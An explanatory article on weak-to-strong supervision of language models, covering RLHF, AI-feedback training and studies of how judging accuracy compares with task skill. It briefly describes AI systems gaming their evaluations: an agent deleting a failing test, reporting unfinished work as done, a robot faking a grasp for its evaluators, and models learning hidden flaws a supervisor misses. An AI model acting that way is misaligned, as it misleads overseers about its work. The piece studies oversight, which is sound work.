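# Can a language model supervise a task it cannot do?

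## Training a model on another model's judgements

Developers train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict text, and picks up most of its knowledge that way. Later it attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, a program can do the scoring by running the code or checking the answer against a key. The rest require judgement, and since 2022 the judge has often been another language model.

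Training on another model's judgements is cheap and fast, but that model may be bad at the task. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave 50 mazes to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It solved 10% of them, and none that needed more than three moves. They also showed it 100 mazes, each with the path an agent had taken, and asked whether the agent had reached the goal. Half of the paths did, and the model was right 77% of the time. If GPT-4 Turbo is asked which of an agent's two attempts at a maze is better, and it cannot solve that maze itself, can its answer help train the agent?

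In this section, "supervisor" means the model that judges, which papers also call the judge, verifier or monitor. The "trained model" is the model or agent being judged, which papers also call the student, generator or policy.

### The training chain

The modern form of the method comes from a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, and its first supervisors were people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error using a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but a backflip has no score, and a formula for scoring it is fiddly to write. The researchers had people compare attempts instead.

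First, the agent acts while software records the states it passes through and the actions it takes. The record of one attempt is called a rollout. Christiano and colleagues cut clips of one to two seconds from these rollouts.

Next the supervisor sees two clips side by side and picks the better one. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reproduces a screen with four buttons for this: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The choice is a preference label. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards "can't tell" responses.

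The next step is to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any attempt a score, so that its scores agree as closely as possible with the preference labels. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, more than any person can watch, so the reward model learns the person's preferences from a small sample and scores the rest.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the reward model's score. In the 2017 system, all the steps ran in parallel, and labellers received new clips as the agent improved. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected labels only at the beginning, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

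With this set-up, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to label. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. The backflip is the usual precedent for supervising a task one cannot do, but it doesn't quite fit, since the labellers were the researchers themselves and nobody tested whether they could have steered Hopper through a flip by hand.

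For language models, a prompt replaces the game and two written responses replace the clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still presents the same chain as the standard one, usually after a round in which the model imitates answers written by people. The survey's practical reason for using comparisons is that it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the trained model drifts far from where it started, because otherwise it may find responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*,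 RLHF data from ordinary chats made up the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4.

### From preferences to scores

A preference label gives an order and no amounts. To get scores out of it, the chain needs an assumption about how scores produce preferences, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If attempt A has the score r_A and attempt B the score r_B, then

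P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of 105 and 104. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from the supervisor's choices. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the supervisor's choice. If the current gap is 1 in favour of A, a label for A has a loss of 0.31 and a label for B has a loss of 1.31, so surprising labels change the scores most. If supervisors choose A over B in 73 of 100 such comparisons, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest total loss. If they choose A in 99 of 100, the best gap is about 4.6.

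Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The predicted probability of a preference therefore never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

The formula turns the supervisor's choices into numbers and has no term for whether A really is better. The numbers can be more accurate than the choices only to the extent that the network averages out occasional mistakes across many similar pairs.

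### Putting a model in the labeller's seat

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Anthropic replaced people with a language model at one step of training, comparing responses for harmlessness. The team wanted an assistant that would not help with harmful requests. It kept 135,296 existing comparisons in which people had judged which response was more helpful. For harmlessness, it gave a language model a prompt containing a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and a principle such as choosing the response that a wise and polite person would give. The label was the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next thing to write. It could therefore record a 60 to 40 preference, whereas a person clicking a button has to choose one response or declare a tie. This produced 182,831 comparisons, and the rest of training ran as before.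 The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than the one trained on human labels alone. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the human harmlessness labels came from a period when labellers tended to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers who did the final rating had instructions to mark such answers down.

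Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained two copies of a small version of Google's PaLM 2, one on human preferences and the other on preference labels generated by a large PaLM 2. People then rated the outputs of each against those of the same small model before reinforcement learning.

| What the raters measured | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
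|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also found that the order in which the two responses appear affects the labeller's choice, especially when the labeller is a small model. To correct for this bias, they asked for each judgement twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results.

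Another of their experiments is closer to the maze question because the labeller was the same size as the model being trained. Raters still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, so the supervisor doesn't have to be the larger model. But a small PaLM 2 can write a passable summary, so we can learn little from the experiment about a supervisor that fails at the task.

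More recent work deliberately uses a weaker model as the supervisor. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a reward model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to match the preferences of a one-billion-parameter model, using the Bradley-Terry formula and the same kind of graded label.

Some systems leave out the separate reward model. Lee and colleagues also tried this, having the labeller rate each response from 1 to 10 during training and using the rating as the reward. One advantage is that this avoids relying on a reward model fitted to early attempts, which becomes less accurate as the trained model changes. Another variant replaces the comparison with a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question, and the supervisor checks the response against each criterion. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preferences and rubrics, describes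 them as the two dominant forms of feedback where no program can check the answer.

Small models can supervise rubric-based training well. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to provide the reward, and the trained model's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an eight-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.594. The judges differed in method as well as size, since the small one was a trained probe and the large one wrote out its verdicts, so this comparison doesn't show that smaller judges are better.

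### Doing, judging and noticing

Task competence is how often a model succeeds when it does the task itself, while judging accuracy is how often its verdicts on others' attempts are right. Judging accuracy can be high even when task competence is low, just as many people who can't sing in tune can hear a wrong note.

In the maze tests, GPT-4 solved five mazes, or 10%, and judged paths with 77% accuracy. Part of that gap comes from chance. Random moves almost never solve a sizeable maze, whereas a coin toss judges half of a balanced set of paths correctly. A judge who knew the answer for 54 paths out of 100 and tossed a coin for the other 46 would also score 77% on average. Even 54 is more than one would expect from a model that solved only five mazes.

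How well a model can supervise a task it cannot do also depends on what it has to detect. Suppose a bookkeeper goes through a box of receipts, sorted into envelopes, and gets the total wrong. Someone has to add up at least some of the receipts again to catch the error. If another bookkeeper leaves half the envelopes sealed and still hands in a total for the whole box, anyone who sees the sealed envelopes can tell that something is wrong, even if they are bad at arithmetic. This second case is a behavioural failure, meaning conduct that departs from what the employer intended, whether or not the total is correct.

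Behavioural failures in AI systems include cheating on a test, reporting unfinished work as done, and goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. If a weak supervisor can help at all, it is most likely to help by catching these failures, because noticing them may take less skill than redoing the work.

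OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The human evaluators knew what grasping is, but they approved because they could not judge depth from the picture. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

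A supervisor that accepts or rejects single attempts can reject good ones or accept bad ones, and a figure like 77% hides the mixture. The true positive rate is the share of good attempts that the supervisor accepts. The false positive rate is the share of bad attempts that it accepts. Here are two invented supervisors, each judging 50 good and 50 bad attempts:

| | Lenient supervisor | Strict supervisor |
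|---|---|---|
| Good attempts accepted | 45 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Bad attempts accepted | 18 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 10% |
| Judging accuracy | 77% | 77% |

Both get 77 verdicts right, and the first rate minus the second is 54 points for both. This difference is called Youden's index, and it is zero when verdicts carry no information.

In training, however, attempts are rarely half good and half bad, and early on most of them fail. In a batch of 100 attempts with only 10 good ones, the lenient supervisor accepts 9 of the good ones and about 32 bad ones, so roughly four in five of the attempts it rewards are failures. The strict one accepts about 6 good and 9 bad. Its judging accuracy on this batch is 87%, against 67% for the lenient one, although both apply the same standards as before. A supervisor that rejected everything would be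 more accurate than either, at 90%, but would give the trained model nothing to learn from.

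## Why judging can be easier than doing

A supervisor that cannot do a task may still judge attempts at it, because doing the task means searching through many possibilities, while judging means checking one. For example, the number 1,022,117 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. One can find them by hand by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 168 primes fail, and the next one, 1,009, works. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 1,009 × 1,013.

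Each extra digit in the smaller factor makes this search at least seven times longer but adds only slightly to the work of multiplying. Faster ways of factoring exist, but nobody has published one that lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen 600-digit number. The same computer can multiply two 300-digit factors in a fraction of a second.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to written reasoning, which it treats as a path of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. If a proof has 20 steps and there are three plausible moves at each step, there are about 3.5 billion paths to search, but a checker only has to check the 20 steps in the finished proof.

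Judging can also be easier than doing because recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this from the difficulty of search. People often fail to recall a name that they would immediately pick out of a list, and a model may likewise recognise a fact that it can't produce.

### What P versus NP leaves open

Computer scientists have a precise version of the search argument. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, which would mean that checking is sometimes fundamentally easier than solving, but nobody has proved it.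 Even a proof wouldn't show that factoring is one of those problems, because factoring is in NP but might also be in P.

The conjecture concerns the best possible program and how its work grows on the hardest cases. A language model is not the best possible program, and it may not carry out the check when asked. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that a problem's complexity should matter little to a model that works by approximate retrieval (roughly, recalling something similar from its training text).

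Researchers tested GPT-4 on problems that are easy to check by rule. One was graph colouring, where the solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. The checker only has to look at each connection. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again, its results got worse on almost all the problems, because it often rejected valid solutions. With an ordinary program as the checker, results improved a lot. Most of that gain remained when the researchers dropped the criticism and asked the same question again until the program approved an answer. GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about those of current models.

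Even when checking a proof takes much less work than finding it, a decent checker can make enough mistakes to reject good work. Suppose it wrongly faults a sound step 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that a correct 20-step proof passes is then 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the checker rejects nearly two thirds of the correct proofs it sees.

### Comparing takes less than a verdict

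Multiplying 1,009 by 1,013 reverses the factoring problem. It involves little searching, and the obvious way to verify an answer is to do the multiplication again. But a supervisor that only has to choose the better of two answers, 1,022,117 and 1,022,118, can look at the last digit. Nine times three is 27, so the product must end in 7, and the first answer is better. The supervisor still doesn't know that this answer is right, since 1,022,127 also ends in 7. Comparing two answers can therefore take less knowledge than checking whether one is right, which can in turn take less than finding the answer, as the factoring example showed.

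Comparisons also cancel some errors. A supervisor that overrates every answer to a hard question by two points will accept some bad answers, but it will still rank the answers correctly. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the shared error does not affect the reward model.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) rely on judging being easier than doing to train a model to write fiction. A score out of ten means little for a story, but a reader can often say which of two stories is better. The model's supervisor is a frozen copy of itself. The paper also defines a generation-verification gap that researchers can measure. A model writes several responses to a prompt, compares them and picks one. It has the gap if its picks are better on average than its single attempts, according to some outside measure of quality.

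A model can have a positive generation-verification gap even if it judges only slightly better than chance. For example, a model's attempts might have a quality of 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. If it writes two attempts and picks the better one 60% of the time when they differ, its picks average 0.51, compared with 0.50 for single attempts. The gap is positive but tiny. A positive gap therefore shows that the model's preferences contain some information, but not whether they contain enough to be useful.

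The drawback of comparisons is that they don't show whether either option is good. A supervisor that only picks the better of two stories can't report that both are dull.

### Faults that show without the answer

The last-digit trick works because a correct answer must meet many conditions, and an answer that fails any one of them is wrong. The same is true of conduct. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program so that its tests pass, and the agent deletes the failing test. A supervisor that cannot repair the program can still detect the deletion in the record. To recognize it as a failure, the supervisor needs only the information that the developer wanted the program repaired.

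The argument for a weak supervisor is most promising when the supervisor checks a record for misconduct, because it may not have to redo any of the work. But finding no misconduct doesn't show that the answer is right, so a supervisor that looks only at conduct will accept every honest mistake. The supervisor also needs to know what the developer intended, and the record has to include the relevant action.

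### A model that checks what it cannot produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a neural network can learn to judge a task without learning to do it.

They study a kind of reward model that is also a text generator. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this implicit reward model has no special last layer for scores, and takes the score of a response y from the probability of writing it:

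r(y) = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model writes y, π(y) is the probability after training, and β is a fixed positive number. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely. This looks like a poor design for a judge, because training can raise the scores of correct responses only by making the model more likely to write them. If correct responses are hard to write, one would expect them to be hard to judge too.

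In the proof, a model is a verifier with margin δ if every correct response scores at least δ more than every incorrect one. The counterexample is the original model with the probability of each correct response multiplied by exp(δ/β), and all probabilities then divided by their new total so that they add up to 1. The division lowers all scores by the same amount, so each correct response scores exactly δ more than each incorrect one. The new model ranks every such pair correctly, but its probability of writing a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times the original model's.

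With β at 1 and δ at 3, that factor is about 20. If the original model wrote a correct response once in a billion tries, the new one does so about once in 50 million, even though it judges perfectly. The factor also doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so it can't offset a chance of success that collapses as problems grow.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that training will produce one. To test whether it can, Razin and colleagues ran an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point once. Finding one is a classic hard problem in NP, while checking one means following the route and seeing whether each connection exists.

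The researchers generated random networks of ten points. Each network began with a random Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point once, so that at least one solution existed. Every other possible connection then had a 20% chance of being added. For each network, they paired an order of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle with one that did not. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, on 1,000 of these pairs using the Bradley-Terry loss, and kept 200 for testing. They then asked the trained implicit reward model to write a Hamiltonian cycle itself, once for each network in both sets.

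| | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs ranked correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Test pairs ranked correctly | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles written | cannot write | 0 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Networks of eight and twelve points gave similar results, as did other training settings.

The result of zero is less striking than it looks, because 1,200 random guesses would probably have found no cycle either. A network made this way has about 11 Hamiltonian cycles on average, so a random order of the points is correct about once in 16,000 tries. The model showed no visible sign of having learned to solve the problem, but it might have found a cycle with more tries. The judging test may also have been easy. A wrong order drawn at random would use about six connections that the network lacks, so a model could do well by roughly counting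 the missing connections. Wrong orders with only one missing connection would be a harder test.

The model learned to judge from 1,000 correct labels, which the researchers could provide because they knew which orders were correct. In practice, a supervisor often has to judge a task for which nobody has provided correct labels.

### Who relies on the argument

Jan Leike, who worked on the backflip experiment, used this argument to support OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposes that models do most of this research while people, with help from other models, evaluate it. The plan saves effort only if evaluating work is easier than producing it, which Leike thinks is generally true. He repeated the claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

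Many of his examples are from everyday life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Companies judge employees in far less time than the employees spend working. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper there takes at least 1,000 hours to produce, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

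That figure is weaker support than it seems. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly because both would reject the same papers. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. The reviews evidently contain some information, and 12 hours is little time to spend getting it. But the reviewers are also experts who write such papers themselves.

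In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a related "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Sudoku is hard to solve but trivial to check, and a layperson can see whether a website like Instagram works, though it took a team of engineers years to build. Wei also lists tasks without this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

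Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier, such as writing an answer key for a maths problem or a good set of tests for a program. But with a key, even a supervisor that knows no mathematics can mark the answers. Many of the successes behind verifier's law relied on this kind of preparation, so they are weak evidence of how well a language model can judge without it.

### Flaws that someone has hidden

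John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the argument that judging is easier than doing rests on a biased sample. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P versus NP can at most show that checking is easier than solving for problems of that kind. He thinks everyday experience has the same bias, because people prefer to hand over work they can check.

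His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. In practice, checking gets hard when a product must have no flaws anywhere and its maker may have hidden one. For example, a login program could accept both the right password and a secret string of 12 lower-case letters. Adding the secret string takes one extra line of code, but a tester who tries a million strings per second would need about 3,000 years to get through them all. Reading the code is much faster if the line is in plain view, but someone who wanted to hide it would disguise it.

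Leike accepts much of this. He warns that inputs designed to deceive may be far harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Checking can be harder than doing even without deception. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models were better at writing software tests than at telling which tests were correct.

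One reply to Wentworth is that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can reject whatever it can't follow and ask for a plainer version or a proof. This works as long as good work can take a form the supervisor understands. Otherwise the supervisor rejects good attempts along with bad ones, and there may be little left to reward.

Another reply is that the job could be split, with one model searching for flaws and the supervisor only checking its claims. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming it is usually easy once somebody points to the line and explains the attack. Wentworth answers that people wouldn't notice the flaws that fool them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. And if the searching model reports nothing, the supervisor still doesn't know whether the program is safe.

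Leike's examples best fit work whose quality is visible in use and which nobody gains by faking, as with a football match or a phone's screen. Wentworth's fit work that one hidden flaw ruins, such as secure software. Alignment research probably includes both kinds, and *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* likewise treats some parts of the field as easier to evaluate than others. A language model can learn to produce work with hidden flaws without any intention to deceive, because training rewards whatever the supervisor accepts, including work whose flaws the supervisor can't see.

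## How closely judging skill follows task skill

If judging is easier than doing, a model should be able to judge some tasks that it does badly. Researchers test this by having the same models do a task and judge attempts at it. In an early test, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues had four models answer trivia questions and then grade answers to trivia questions. The models did worse at grading. Some later studies have found that models judge better than they do the task, some that they judge worse, and some that the two skills are closely tied. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure these skills.

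Task competence and judging accuracy are not directly comparable because, as with the mazes, guessing helps a judge far more than a solver. For a fairer comparison, consider a method any judge can use, which is to answer the question itself and accept only matching answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and wrong answers rarely match each other. It accepts 60% of the correct answers and almost none of the wrong ones, so its Youden's index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is about 0.6, the same as its task competence.

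A judge whose index is above its task competence recognises some answers that it could not have produced, while one whose index is far below it would do better to answer the question itself and compare. The index from answering and comparing is somewhat lower when the judge's own wrong answers match the wrong answers it is judging. In the worst case they all match, and the index is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2.

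### Fifteen models in both roles

The broadest test, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196), and verbal and scientific reasoning (901). Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and its share of correct attempts measured its task competence. The average share across all 15 models measured how easy the problem was.

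Each model then judged attempts by all the models, usually four correct and four wrong ones from each model on each problem. Without seeing an answer key, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct attempts it accepted and the share of wrong attempts it rejected. This is 50% when verdicts carry no information, and 75% corresponds to an index of 0.5.

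Judges accepted more of the correct attempts on easier problems, but the share of wrong attempts they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct attempt when a hard problem leads them to a wrong answer. A second model read GPT-4o's reasoning and found such a solving mistake in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems, which leaves most of them unexplained. It would also help to know how often GPT-4o made a solving mistake but still accepted a correct attempt.

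Judging an attempt by comparing it with one's own answer can be less accurate than guessing when a problem has few possible answers. If a question has three options and a judge always picks a wrong one, the judge rejects every correct attempt. It also accepts about half of the wrong attempts, because there are two wrong options and it has picked one of them. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 25%. The researchers use this to explain why judges scored below 50% on hard verbal-reasoning problems, some of which had only three options. A supervisor that usually fails at a task should therefore avoid judging by redoing it.

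### Better models make less visible mistakes

The share of wrong attempts a judge caught depended mainly on which model had written them. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its index on Qwen3-32B's solutions could therefore be at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one. Nearly all the judges caught a smaller share of the stronger models' mistakes in all three fields, though the two Qwen models may also share some blind spots that widened this particular gap.

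The reason seems to be that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, getting basic arithmetic wrong or never reaching a final answer. Zhou and colleagues checked 98,782 wrong attempts and found that these faults were rarer when the model that wrote the attempt was better at the task. A strong model more often misses a case early on and then reasons consistently from the mistake.

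Supervision gets harder for a weak supervisor as a trained model improves, because the model makes fewer surface faults, which are the ones the supervisor can notice without solving the problem.

### How much task competence adds

Averaged over all problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It changed once the researchers sorted the problems by difficulty. Their examples from mathematics give an idea of the sizes involved:

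| Difficulty (average share of attempts that succeed) | Judge | Task competence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (20–30%) | Qwen2.5-72B | about 40% | about 70% |
| Hard (20–30%) | Qwen3-32B | about 60% | about 70% |
| Medium (40–50%) | A weaker model | about 50% | about 70% |
| Medium (40–50%) | Qwen3-32B | about 80% | about 75% |

On hard problems, better solvers were no better as judges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable judging requires a minimum level of task competence, which none of the 15 models reached on these problems. That may be right, but the experiment can't confirm that such a minimum exists without a model above it.

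On medium problems, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. In the table, 30 more points of task competence come with only five more points of judging accuracy. A supervisor can therefore be much worse than another at the task but only slightly worse at judging it.

On the easiest problems, task skill no longer predicts judging skill, because almost every model can solve them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had a task competence of nearly 100%, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. Some judges evidently missed mistakes in problems they could solve.

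None of these figures shows much of an advantage in judging. On medium problems, Qwen3-32B had an index of 0.5. With a task competence of 80%, it could have solved each problem itself, compared answers, and reached roughly 0.6, even if its own wrong answers always matched the ones it was judging. On the easiest problems, comparing answers would have been almost perfect. Seeing the attempt apparently misled the judge about things it could have worked out. When a prompt required the judge to solve the problem first, it still accepted a smaller share of correct attempts on harder problems, and it still found stronger models' mistakes harder to catch.

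Each judge then filtered the attempts, keeping only those it accepted. On very easy problems, very hard problems and attempts by strong models, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as useful as GPT-4o because neither helped much. Filtering there raised the share of correct attempts by at most about 10 percentage points.

GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. Two models that reason at length before answering showed largely the same patterns, although they caught more mistakes on easier problems.

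### Checking olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step proofs for 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Human experts, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 proofs. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and found 58% of the steps correct.

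Each of the three models also judged the steps of its own proofs. On all but a few problems, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This result makes Pandit and colleagues optimistic that a supervisor may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

But a judge can be more accurate than one that accepts everything and still miss most wrong steps. The accuracy of a judge that accepts everything equals the share of correct steps, so if 58 of 100 steps are correct, it is right 58 times. A judge that accepts 55 of the correct steps and catches only 4 of the 42 wrong ones is right 59 times, but its index is only about 0.04.

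The better evidence for an advantage comes from the researchers' main test, in which 29 judges marked all the proofs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 completely correct proofs out of 72, a task competence under 6%. Its scores as a judge imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct proofs and rejected about 59% of the flawed ones, which gives an index above 0.5. Rejecting a flawed proof counted as a success even if the judge objected to the wrong step, so this measure somewhat overstates judging skill.

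The figure also mixes easy and hard cases. More than a third of the proofs were Claude Sonnet 4's own. Nearly all of these were flawed, and every judge found the mistakes in them the easiest to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 was poor at finding mistakes in the other two models' proofs, which it would have to do to supervise a stronger model.

Weaker judges failed by approving nearly everything. Based on its scores, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Another open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved a claim for one input and then treated it as true in general. Models that were better at solving hard mathematics were generally better judges, and Pandit and colleagues, like Zhou's team, suspect that judging requires a minimum level of solving ability.

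OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B judged better when it reasoned longer. Its score rose from 61 at the shortest reasoning setting to 75 at the longest, on a 100-point scale that combines accepting correct steps with catching wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 short verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference. Many random mistakes would have cancelled out in the vote, so the smaller model must have been making largely the same mistakes each time.

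### Recognising what a model cannot recall

A model is better at judging a fact than stating it when it has seen the fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to produce it. For *The Future of Facts*, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they asked each model to state the facts and to say whether a proposed answer was right. The models learned to verify the facts before they learned to state them, and the gap between the two skills usually closed with more training. It opened again when the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, because the ability to state the original facts faded faster than the ability to verify them.

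Real facts gave a similar result. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for 50% of NBA basketball games from around 2013. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for an index of 0.68. This is clearly higher than it could have reached by recalling each score and comparing, so the model recognised some scores that it could not produce. Unlike with the olympiad proofs, more reasoning made little difference to either skill, because a basketball score has no steps to work through. For many old lottery draws, which few texts mention, the models could neither produce nor verify the numbers.

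Recognition also makes some wrong answers hard to reject. When the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but also accepted the old one. Commercial models were similarly less likely to reject a wrong song for a given position on the American music charts if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) found that many models were much better at judging whether wording was appropriate to a situation than at producing appropriate wording themselves.

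A model may be able to judge better than its written verdicts suggest. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that extracts a judgement from a model's internal activations. On reasoning benchmarks, the probe extracted accurate judgements from small models that wrote poor answers. This could make weak supervisors more useful, but training the probe requires examples with reliable labels.

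### When a model judges its own answers

Most of the evidence against models being better at judging than at answering comes from models that judge themselves. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) had two models answer questions about a passage and then judge their own answers. The passage was the only source of information, so the test depended little on what the models had memorised. On three of four benchmarks, the models were more accurate at answering than at judging. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several pieces of information.

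Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, a rough guide to which parts of a text a model is using. The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging than when answering, and they gave very little to the answer they were judging. In theory, judging has an advantage because the model can check the answer against the evidence, but these models seem to have done little checking.

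The way of counting may account for some of the result. As with the proofs, a judge that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the model that wrote them. The easier the questions, the harder this is to beat. Here is an invented judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 90 | 50 |
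| Correct answers accepted | 81 | 45 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 30 |
| Right verdicts out of 100 | 87 | 75 |

Judging looks worse than answering on the easy questions (87 against 90) and much better on the hard ones (75 against 50), even though the judge is equally good in both cases, with an index of 0.5. If Bandyopadhyay's accuracy is the plain share of right verdicts, MuSiQue may be the exception only because the models got more of its questions wrong. A balanced test set, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

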